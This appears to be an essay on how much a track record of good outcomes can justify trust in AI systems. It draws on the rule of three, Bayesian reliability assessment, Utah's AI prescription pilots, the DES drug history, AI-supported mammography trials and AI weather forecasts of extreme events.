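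AI systems can be tested in trials too. A ministry could randomly assign some grant rounds to staff who use the system and others to staff who do not, then compare the projects each group funded. London asks for similar trials in medicine, measuring results that matter to patients, before hospitals adopt a system.

The second difference is that a drug's active molecule stays the same, so the results of older aspirin trials still apply to tablets made this year, at least for similar patients. The grant system may run on a different snapshot from the one its reputation is based on. London calls for repeated audits mainly because clinical conditions change, but they are also needed when the system itself changes.

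Doctors also know which conditions a drug has been tested for. London wants AI systems similarly restricted to tasks on which they have proved accurate. This restriction is easier to apply to a program that looks for disease in retinal photographs than to a language model that people ask about almost anything.

Some critics object that accuracy does not guarantee better health. A doctor has to interpret the system's answer, and may do better with a less accurate system whose reasoning she can follow. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, likewise argues that the combined performance of the person and the system matters most. A trial that measures patients' health would capture this effect, so the objection does not rule out testing. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, finds the case against autonomous black boxes in medicine compelling, but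 does not extend it to every tool that lacks an explanation.

### What understanding adds

People who understand why a method works can predict when it will stop working. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, and in the hospital data they were. This was because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. If a hospital had used the network's scores to decide who needed intensive care, it would have denied that care to asthmatic patients who needed it to survive. The network's past accuracy didn't reveal this danger, because no hospital had yet used it that way.

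London replies that users need to understand the data and the decision rather than the network's inner workings. The network was good at predicting deaths under existing care, so hospitals should use it only for that. His reply is sound, but somebody still has to know how hospitals treat asthma. The same need for background knowledge applies to the account in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which explains how a tool can count as reliable under a specified range of conditions. Tests can show where that range ends, but only for conditions that someone thinks to test.

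Understanding can also reveal an error before it harms anyone. A toxicologist can reject a manioc recipe without waiting for a family to fall ill. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. Durán blames inadequate software testing, cryptic error messages and the lack of a backup safety mechanism. Engineers could have found these faults by examining the design, but the faults showed up in the treatment record only after patients were injured.

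A developer can partly meet this objection by testing a new system on old cases whose outcomes are known, without acting on its answers. Tools meant to explain AI systems are a less certain remedy. Hatherley cites research in which such tools gave reassuring explanations even for untrained models. In some cases, using a system with an explanation tool produced worse results than using the system alone. People who rely on these explanations may overlook errors because they wrongly believe they understand the system.

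Another objection is that a person who cannot see the reasons for an answer may miss *defeaters*, facts that cancel their grounds for trusting it. Lange distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the answer is wrong, as when the official learns that a recommended charity closed last month. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the source is unreliable in this case, as when the official learns that the system read only the first ten pages of each application. The second kind may be especially easy to miss.

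Lange describes four situations in which users should withhold or reconsider their trust:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system was tested.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has relevant evidence that the system has probably not considered.

The official can notice some of these from outside, for instance when an experienced colleague disagrees. The last is harder, because he has to guess what the system took into account. If a charity's treasurer was arrested yesterday, an application from last spring cannot include that. But if the charity once had another name, the official may not know whether the system connected the two names.

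Lange also argues that AI systems lack the warning signs that human experts give, such as hesitation and self-doubt. This is less true of language models, which can express doubt and contradict themselves, though users would have to test whether these signs appear when the models are wrong. He thinks few current systems meet his conditions for deference. Medical imaging tools come closest when they have a narrow task, have passed clinical validation and give doctors a way to question odd results.

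One reply is that users need not find every defeater themselves. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes a division of labour in which experts document, test, audit and monitor a system, while the public receives assurance that this work meets proper standards. Similarly, people who take aspirin do not look for new side effects, because they expect doctors and regulators to warn them.

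*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people who act on a system's results must assess its trustworthiness, because errors can have serious moral and legal consequences. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen doubts that existing accounts, including Durán and Formanek's, fit how trust works in science. Scientists trust colleagues who can answer for their work, which software cannot do. Auditors and suppliers can answer for the software, but only if they monitor the system that the official uses.

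An update can itself be an undercutting defeater. Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases in which even experts cannot explain why a new version answers a question differently from the old one. Human advisers change their minds too, but Hatherley points out that people can ask them why, and that each adviser usually influences fewer decisions than an AI system does. People can also ask a language model why its answer changed, but its explanation is another opaque answer. The new version may be better, but the official still needs a reason to apply the old record to it, and he won't know this if the update was unannounced.

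Good outcomes can justify trust in a system that nobody fully understands, but only if someone knows what the system's track record measured, under what conditions, and whether those conditions still hold.

### How people respond to records

In practice, people draw conclusions from very short records. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) ran an online experiment with 900 participants and kept 810 after excluding the fastest and slowest 5%, as planned in advance. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided after each sequence whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Three groups saw the same sequences, but one believed they came from an AI model's predictions of share prices, another from a person's predictions, and the third from dice.

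The researchers compared responses to mostly successful sequences with responses to the same sequences with successes and failures swapped. When people believed the source was human, they counted on the next result being a success 61 percentage points more often after the mostly successful sequences. The difference was 56 points for AI and 30 for dice. The dice result clearly differs from the other two. The gap between AI and humans is less certain because it was statistically significant in a regression but not in a direct comparison.

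Participants also tended to expect the dice results to reverse. They were less likely to count on another success when the successes came late in the sequence. The order made little difference for AI and human predictions.

These responses do not match how informative the records were. Participants knew that each roll succeeded or failed against an unknown threshold that stayed fixed throughout a sequence. If a roll had to exceed the threshold, and every threshold from one to six was equally likely, six successes in eight rolls would make another success about 70% likely, while two would make it about 30% likely, so the dice records were quite informative. Daily share prices are very hard to predict, so eight predictions reveal little about a forecaster's skill, yet people responded more strongly to those records. Because participants could only answer yes or no, the results do not show how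 confident they were.

Afterwards, participants learned how well they had done and chose an AI or a human source for one more round. Among those who had seen AI predictions, 65% chose AI again after good feedback and 47% after bad feedback. Those who had seen human predictions chose AI more often, 75% after good feedback and 88% after bad. Curiosity about the other source may explain some of this switching. But about four in five people in the dice group, who had seen no predictions from either source, also chose AI.

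## How much a run of good outcomes proves

In the experiment by Herold and colleagues, people judged forecasters by eight outcomes. By the usual statistical standard, even eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a failure rate of 31%. The official in the ministry can calculate how long a record he needs if he assumes that his system never changes and that every failure shows at once. Both assumptions favour the system, but updates change it (see "How much of an old record an updated system inherits") and some harms take time to appear (see "What a short record leaves out").

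### The rule of three

A *failure-free run* is a stretch of use, counted in cases or in time, with no observed failure. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, so one outcome doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance of a failure-free run of n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails in 3% of cases has about a 1 in 21 chance of getting through 100 cases without failing.

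To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n failure-free cases, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 failure-free cases the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%.

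The bound means that if the rate were above it, a failure-free run this long would happen less than one time in 20. That is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on how probable the various rates were before the run.

The same reasoning applies to systems that run continuously. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt), which equals 5% when λ is about 3/t. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻ˣ per hour therefore takes about 3 × 10ˣ failure-free hours. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives this requirement and the one for 99% confidence, which is 4.6 × 10ˣ hours.

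| Failure rate to rule out, per case or per hour | Failure-free cases or hours for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. If the record contains one failure, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, and with two failures it becomes 6.3. So after one failure, the official needs a record more than 50% longer to support the same claim.

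### How long a good run will last

The official may care less about the failure rate than about whether his system will get through the coming years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates the chance of this for an observer who knows only that a system has run for a time t0 without failing.

They assume a constant but unknown failure rate λ, so that the chance of surviving a further time t is e^(−λt). To represent ignorance, they treat all values of λ as equally likely at the start, which statisticians call a flat prior. A system with a high rate would probably have failed already, so the failure-free run makes high rates less credible. Each rate's weight falls in proportion to e^(−λt0), the chance that a system with that rate would have survived so far. Rescaled so that the weights add up to one, they become t0 × e^(−λt0).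 The last step is to average the chance of future survival over all rates, using these weights:

∫ e^(−λt) × t0 × e^(−λt0) dλ = t0/(t0 + t)

When t equals t0, the probability is one half, so however long the run has been, this observer gives the system an even chance of lasting as long again. The weights also agree with the rule of three, since 95% of the total weight lies on rates below about 3/t0. Someone who starts with a flat prior can therefore correctly read the 95% bound as a 95% probability that the rate is below about 3/t0.

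Under the formula, a new AI system with one failure-free year has a 1/31 chance, or about 3%, of getting through another 30 years without failure. A hypothetical tradition with 300 failure-free years has a 300/330 chance, or about 91%. For a 95% chance, a system always needs a record 19 times as long as the period ahead, which here means 570 failure-free years.

A 3% chance of going 30 years without a single failure does not mean that the system is bad. A system that fails once in ten years on average would have only a 5% chance of such a run, and for many purposes that failure rate is excellent. The gap between 3% and 91% reflects how much the observer has seen of each system, and the AI system could be the more reliable of the two.

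### What a prior contributes

Littlewood and Strigini admit that their flat prior is unrealistic. It gives a rate of a million failures a year the same initial weight as a rate of one a year, so before any use the formula gives a system no chance of running without failure for any length of time. Few people are that pessimistic about a product that a competent company has tested. Another common way to represent ignorance weights each failure rate λ by 1/λ, which favors low rates. After a failure-free run, that version gives no usable answer because the weights don't add up to a finite total. No starting point is neutral, so the official has to choose one and defend it.

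Evidence from other systems can supply a better prior. Suppose several earlier systems ran for a combined 99 years without a failure, and the official has good reason to think they fail at the same rate as his. Adding his own system's year gives 100, and the chance of 30 more years without a failure becomes 100/130, or 77%. Without that year it would have been 99/129, which also rounds to 77%, so nearly all his confidence comes from the other systems.

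Littlewood and Strigini make the same point with a stricter requirement. An engineer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand hours. They show that, for a broad family of priors, the engineer can reach this conclusion only if they nearly believed it before the test. In the most favourable example, the engineer must give the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test, and a thousand hours without failure raises that to 50%.

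Understanding how something works can give us well-founded expectations before we see its record, as when a toxicologist judges a manioc recipe from its chemistry. Engineers can build a bridge to carry much more than its expected load and then rely on it under ordinary traffic. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this seldom works for software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs instead of under some measurable strain. A company's past products are also uncertain guides, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Even if the products were similar enough, a company whose last ten all met a standard would have only an 11/12 chance of meeting it again, if we began with no knowledge of its success rate. The remaining 1/12 chance of falling short is too high for a safety-critical system.

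A prior can also add unjustified confidence. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) study assessors who will commit to only a few probabilities, such as the probability that the failure rate is below one in a million. Many priors are consistent with those few probabilities, and conservative Bayesian inference finds the one that gives the least favourable result.

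In an example from Salako and Muhammad, an assessor wants to be 99% confident that software will handle its next 46 cases correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free cases are enough. When they keep only the amount of probability that this prior puts in each of three ranges, the requirement rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000 cases, depending on where they draw the line between two of the ranges. The uniform prior required only about a tenth as many cases because of details of its shape that the assessor may have had no evidence for.

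### How the stakes set the requirement

The rule of three gives the number of failure-free cases required for each break-even failure rate in "The question and the terms it needs". When the loss from a bad recommendation is nine times the gain from a good one, the break-even rate is 10%, which requires 30 failure-free cases. When the loss is 999 times the gain, the rate is one in a thousand, which requires 3,000.

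Being 95% sure that the failure rate is below the limit is a stricter standard than having an expected failure rate below it. With a uniform prior, the expected failure rate after n failure-free cases is 1/(n + 2), which falls below 10% after nine cases. Nine might be enough if the official is choosing which applications to read first. If the decision could ruin someone, he should require much more than an expected rate below the limit.

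No feasible track record could confirm the most demanding reliability requirements. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the figure quoted most often for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. For a safety-critical processor on urban trains, the limit was one failure in a trillion hours, which would take more than 300 million years of failure-free running to confirm under the rule of three.

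Engineers have dealt in two ways with software whose reliability is hard to prove. The guidance for certifying airliner software prescribed good development practice instead of a numerical failure rate, because its drafters concluded that no available method could establish one. Under British nuclear guidance, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems, so designers have to add separate safeguards rather than rely on the software to do better.

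A moderately reliable system may still be worth using if the alternative is worse. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons also fail fairly often. The official's colleagues make mistakes with grant applications too, so he might reasonably accept a system that errs in 5% of cases if they err in 10%. He would need records of both their outcomes and the system's to compare the error rates.

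### Utah's acne prescriptions

In a medical pilot in Utah, decisions about oversight are based on short runs of good outcomes. In October 2026 the state allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month and every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a doctor. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement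 with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

If none of the first 100 prescriptions were wrong, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 3%. With no errors through the 500th patient, it would be 0.6%. (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as the next 500 or so patients, for a total of about 600 and a bound of 0.5%.) The same bounds apply to serious adverse events, of which the pilot allows none. A rate of 0.6% would mean 600 such events among 100,000 patients, so these runs alone cannot show that the system is safe for wide use.

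The rule for moving on also allows some disagreement. If physicians reject five of the first 100 prescriptions, the system still meets the 95% target, but the upper bound on its long-run rate of disagreement is about 10%.

Most of the reassurance about serious harm must therefore come from a prior. The prior here is good because doctors know the common acne treatments well from decades of use. The company's chief medical adviser told KSL that the AI prescribes only topical (skin-applied) treatments and that his team handles anything else. He also said the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If all of those had gone well and had resembled the patients in the pilot, the bound would be 0.03%, but the number of cases means little unless we also know how many had errors.

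A doctor's agreement with an AI's decision is also different from a good outcome for the patient, and reviewers disagree among themselves. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* describes an earlier Utah pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. Physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, and agreement rose to 97% after review by a second physician. The apparent error rate therefore fell from 9% to 3%, although the AI's decisions had not changed.

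Even complete agreement can be mistaken, as it often was among doctors who prescribed bloodletting. To track outcomes, the acne pilot checks in with patients weekly, and the company reports to the state monthly. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also allows outside auditors to receive anonymised data for statistical validation. The agreement lasts 12 months and is explicitly not an endorsement by the state. But if patients' skin improves, the check-ins can't show how much it would have improved with a doctor's prescription or with no prescription at all.

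A run of good outcomes can also miss failures on rare cases. In Utah's Doctronic pilot, physicians review the AI system's first 250 cases before it acts alone, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. If they found no errors, that would bound the overall error rate at 1.2%. But the system covers nearly 200 medications, so each comes up only slightly more than once on average. If all 200 were equally common, any particular one would have a 29% chance of not appearing in the 250 cases. A system that always mishandled one rare drug could easily pass. Utah reduces the possible damage by barring the system from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled or addictive substances, or changing treatment plans, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

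### Many users at once

Many users of an AI system can together build up a record in weeks that would take a single cook decades. If 300 offices use the same system for a year without a failure, and it fails at the same rate in all of them, they have 300 office-years of evidence. Any one office then has a 300/330, or 91%, chance of getting through the next 30 years without a failure, the same as for the tradition with 300 years behind it.

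For the 300 offices together, however, thirty more years would add 9,000 office-years, and the chance of no failure anywhere in that time is 300/9,300, again about 3%. Wide use lets each user learn from the others' experience, but it also creates more opportunities for failure. The record therefore gives a supplier or regulator responsible for all the offices no more assurance than a single user would get from one year of use in one office.

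Wide use is especially good at exposing rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. One user would almost certainly never encounter any given one of these faults, but 5,000 users together would encounter it about once a year. They could learn from these errors only if someone collected their reports.

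Copies of the same software also share its faults. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year across very many installations, until a major outage on 15 January 1990. When many copies of a system receive the same input on the same day, they may all fail together, so the number of copies is a poor guide to how many independent tests the system has had.

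Buyers can also be misled when they choose a system because its record is perfect. If 100 suppliers each sell a system that fails in 3% of cases, about five of those systems will get through their first 100 cases without a failure, by luck. A buyer who looks only at one of those five and applies the rule of three will conclude that its failure rate is probably below 3%, even though the system is no better than the other 95. Surviving traditions can look safer than they were for the same reason.

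### What counts as a case

The rule of three applies only if future cases come from the same mix as past ones. Ladkin gives the example of critical software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. If a customer's data occasionally included that combination but otherwise matched the historical record, the customer would see failures that no one could have predicted from the record.

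Conditions that nobody thought to record can matter as much. In another of Ladkin's examples, a developer had tried to keep a program from depending on satellite positioning signals, and assured assessors that it didn't. When the assessors jammed the signals, the program soon stopped working properly. A failure-free record from places with good reception would not have revealed this dependence.

The software must also start each case afresh, or what remains from earlier cases may affect later ones. Ladkin considers an operating system that runs continuously and keeps a memory of what it has done. Each case then has to be a whole run, from start-up to shutdown, and no two runs are likely to have the same inputs. A client with 100 million failure-free hours may therefore be unable to show that the future will resemble them. The official can count each application as a case if he opens a new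 session for it. But if he puts 50 applications through one long conversation, earlier ones may influence the answers to later ones, so it would be safer to count the conversation as a single case.

Even with separate sessions, similar cases provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose that 500 applications come from 50 funding schemes, ten from each, and that the system gets either all ten applications in a scheme right or all ten wrong. A run of 500 without a failure then amounts to only 50 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 6% instead of 0.6%. Real cases usually fall somewhere between this and full independence, and the official may not know where.

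### When more good results should not reassure

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use conservative Bayesian inference for situations where an assessor suspects that test results are connected. Their model has two unknowns: the probability that a case fails, and the probability that a case fails when the one before it failed. The cases are independent if these probabilities are equal, but failures cluster if the second is higher, as when a self-driving car enters unfamiliar conditions and makes several mistakes in a row.

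A failure-free run can eventually lower confidence in a system, as a simplified calculation shows. An assessor wants to know whether software fails less than once in 10,000 cases. She gives a 75% probability to the software being good, failing once in 100,000 cases on average, and 24% to its being poor, failing once in 10,000. Under both possibilities, failures are independent of one another. She gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the software either fails in every case, with a probability of one in 10,000, or never fails.

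After 100,000 failure-free cases, the assessor can practically rule out the poor independent system, and her confidence in the good one has risen from 75% to about 96%. After a million, her confidence in the good system has dropped to 0.3%, because it has less than one chance in 20,000 of handling that many cases without failing. The connected system has a 99.99% chance of doing so, because its cases amount to a single test. A longer failure-free record therefore fits the pessimistic explanation, that the cases are connected, better than a shorter one does.

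A small doubt about whether tests are independent can therefore have a large effect. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 21,000. If she sees a 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated, the bound rises to one in ten.

This result arguably depends on an artificially bad case. Few real systems either always fail or never fail, and the assessor's confidence falls only because she assumes that the good system fails as often as her beliefs allow. If she thinks the software might have no faults at all, more failure-free cases can no longer reduce her confidence. Even then, if she starts out 70% sure that the software is faultless and gives a 10% probability to connected tests, her confidence can never exceed about 87.5%, however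 many cases succeed. Salako and Zhao consider a faultless system possible for some simple reactor protection software but not for self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning. Their reasoning about cars also applies to language models that answer questions on almost any subject.

The pessimistic explanations also have ordinary versions. The test cases may all have been easy, or the selection method may have missed the kind that causes failures. The people or programs checking the results may be missing errors. Any of these weaknesses would affect every result, so a million good results would add hardly any evidence to the first thousand. The official's record has this problem if his colleagues approve whatever the system recommends.

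More results of the same kind cannot settle the matter, so the official needs different evidence, such as a batch of deliberately difficult applications or an independent check of the reviewers. A few observed failures can also help, because they show that the cases are not all easy and that somebody notices errors. This makes a long run of successes afterwards more convincing. Salako and Zhao find that confidence can then approach certainty, although it takes many more cases. This does not happen if the assessor strongly suspected from the start that the results were connected. To test for missed errors without waiting for a real failure, the official can add 20 recommendations he knows are bad to the pile his colleagues review. If they approve most of them, he should stop counting their approvals as successes.

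## What a short record leaves out

If a system's failure rate never changed and every failure showed immediately, a million people using it for one year would provide as much evidence as one person using it for a million years. The calculations in "How much a run of good outcomes proves" relied on both assumptions. But none of the million users has used the system for more than a year, they have all lived through the same events, and they may all have followed the same bad advice.

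### More users do not bring slow harms forward

Suppose an AI system recommends a diet that slowly damages people's kidneys, and the share of its users who are ill after t years is 10% × (t/20)⁴, or 10% after 20 years. The example is invented, but the risk of many cancers rises at least as steeply with age. The table compares four groups of users.

| Users | Years of use | User-years | Expected number ill so far |
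|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 500,000 | 39 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 100 |

The thousand long-term users have a fiftieth of the combined experience of the million new users, but only the long-term users would reveal the harm. After the first year, there is a 54% chance that none of the million new users is ill, although about 100,000 of them will be if they stay on the diet for 20 years.

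Rapid growth in users makes a record even more recent. If the number of users doubles every six months and nobody leaves, three-quarters of them joined within the past year, and fewer than 2% have used the system for three years or more.

The official in the ministry can correct for delay by counting only the cases that are old enough for a failure to have shown. Suppose his system makes 300 recommendations a month and a bad grant takes two years to show. After 30 months without a failure, only the 1,800 recommendations from the first six months are old enough to count. The rule of three then puts the failure rate below 0.17%, rather than the 0.03% he would get by counting all 9,000. He can make this correction only if he knows how long the slowest serious harm takes to appear, which is sometimes unknown.

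### A drug that harmed the next generation

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors began prescribing to pregnant women in the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. An estimated 5 to 10 million people were exposed to it, counting both the women and the children they were carrying. The doctors saw mostly good outcomes, but most of their patients would have had healthy babies without the drug. In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues in Chicago published a trial in which DES worked no better than a placebo, yet many doctors went on prescribing it. The trial took only a few years, so it could not show the worst harm, which appeared later in the patients' daughters, who were still infants.

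In 1971 Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer in Boston described eight patients aged 15 to 22 with a vaginal cancer that doctors had almost never seen in women so young. Seven of their mothers had taken the drug DES during the pregnancy, but none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. American regulators warned against using DES in pregnancy later that year. Later research put the risk of this cancer at about one in 1,000 exposed daughters.

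A million more prescriptions in 1950 would eventually have caused about 500 more of these cancers, but almost none would have appeared before the daughters reached their teens. Doctors noticed the link as early as they did because the cancer was unusual. If DES had instead given one daughter in 1,000 a common illness, eight cases in Boston would not have surprised anyone. Some other effects of DES were far more frequent but took much longer to establish. In 2011 Robert Hoover and colleagues reported that 33% of exposed daughters had been infertile, compared with 15% of unexposed women. Infertility has many other causes, so a doctor who sees one patient with it has little reason to ask what her mother took.

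Selection over generations can act against a delayed harm even if no one knows how long the harm takes to appear. Researchers who want a faster answer have to decide in advance whom to follow, for how long, and what to look for.

### What a trial can show early and late

Researchers in Sweden planned for delayed results when they tested AI in breast cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI system in the trial marked suspicious areas in each image and gave it a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 105,915 women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, and that half were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening.

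The number of cancers found at screening was available early. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in the first 80,033 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Finding more cancers also does not always help, because some grow so slowly that they would never have made the woman ill.

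A better test is how many cancers the screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years after the last one. For a woman who joined in December 2022, the researchers could have had to wait until the end of 2024 to know whether she had one. The results came out in January 2026, almost five years after the first women joined.

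There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial met its main aim of showing that AI support did not make interval cancers substantially more common. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms.

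In this trial the early and late results were in the same direction, which supports relying on early signs when waiting is impractical. But the researchers could establish this only by waiting. More participants would have reduced the statistical uncertainty, but not the wait. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% fall in interval cancers, and it would still have to follow them for two years. Interval cancers are also a stand-in for deaths from breast cancer, which take longer to count.

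Testing a system on old cases avoids some delays. A developer can give a new system ten-year-old mammograms and compare its answers with what later happened to the women. This works when the outcomes the system has to predict have already occurred. It could not have revealed the harm DES did in 1945, because the children of women who had taken the drug had not yet grown up. The official can run his system on old applications, but only the funded ones have results to compare with. If the system is a language model, he also has to make sure that its training text did not include how the funded projects turned out.

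### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting seems an ideal setting for an AI track record, because forecasters can check forecasts for the whole globe within days. Conventional models calculate the weather from the equations of physics, while AI models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather. Many AI models now beat the best conventional models on average.

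Averages contain little information about rare events. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by training versions of the AI model FourCastNet on weather data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data. For a second, they removed every sample with very low air pressure in the tropics, which excluded nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For a third, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms, to control for the smaller training set. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

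The version trained without strong tropical cyclones failed on these storms. In 2023 the winds of Hurricane Lee increased by 140 kilometres per hour within 24 hours. Every forecast from this version showed Lee weakening at first, then slowly recovering to a moderate Category 3. Nothing in the output indicated an error. The other two versions forecast the intensification fairly well, though about a day late.

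All three versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather and weaker cyclones. A forecaster who compared their everyday records could not have known which one would miss the worst storms, however many days the records covered.

More encouragingly, when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the model still had some skill with Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in other oceans. But strong storms outside the tropics, which work by a different mechanism, had not helped the version trained without strong tropical cyclones.

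### The dispute over record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, as their developers trained them. It compares them with HRES, the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It counts a record whenever the temperature or wind at a place was more extreme than any value there in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, though one heatwave can set many records at neighbouring places.

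The AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, a physics-based model, across all weather in 2020, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather for almost every forecast period. The AI models' errors grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts could not easily go far beyond past records.

In October 2026 other researchers argued that this comparison was unfair. Developers train many AI weather models to minimize the average squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose the old record is 40 degrees, and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39, which is below the record even though there is an even chance of a new one. HRES calculates one physically possible course of events, so it might forecast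 either 36 or 42.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. Three days ahead, the two AI ensembles scored 24% and 21% better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on a standard measure of their probabilities for record heat. Between 39% and 45% of the observed records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the better AI model. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to about the same level, but its overall scores were still worse.

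*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert and colleagues, 2026), which Zhang later co-wrote, explains much of the conflict. HRES tends to win when researchers score only the occasions when an extreme occurred, which leaves false alarms unpenalised. If the scores count false alarms too, AI models generally win. The AI models in this comparison mostly erred by missing extremes, and HRES by predicting extremes that didn't come. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism by also scoring the occasions when a model forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

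Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the AI model FGN predicted the path better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. But it still tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

The newest AI models therefore seem to handle many extremes at least as well as the alternative. The result of Sun and colleagues still stands, because the newer models had strong cyclones in their training data, and predicting a local record is an easier test than predicting a class of storm absent from that data. Researchers needed special tests to establish how well the models handle extremes, and experts with complete data still disagreed about how to score them. The official has far fewer outcomes to judge from and no agreed way to score them.

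Wide use can show how a system handles rare conditions if those conditions are local. Suppose a flood that disrupts local charities hits each region about once a century. If 300 regions use the same grant system, about three of them will have such a flood in an average year, and the others can learn from what the system did there. But if a financial crisis hits all regions together once a century, a one-year record has a 99% chance of not including one, however many users the system has.

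### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose 100 villages each decide for themselves how to process manioc, and each has a 1% chance per year of adopting a dangerous shortcut. On average, one village per year begins using it. The average is the same if all 100 villages instead follow one AI system that has a 1% chance per year of recommending the shortcut to everyone.

Over ten years, the independent villages will probably have about ten failures between them. The villages that share a system have a 90% chance of a perfect record. The shared system looks safer on its short record, although its average rate of harm is the same. When it fails, it fails in all 100 villages, so there are no healthy neighbours for comparison, unlike in Bas-Zaire.

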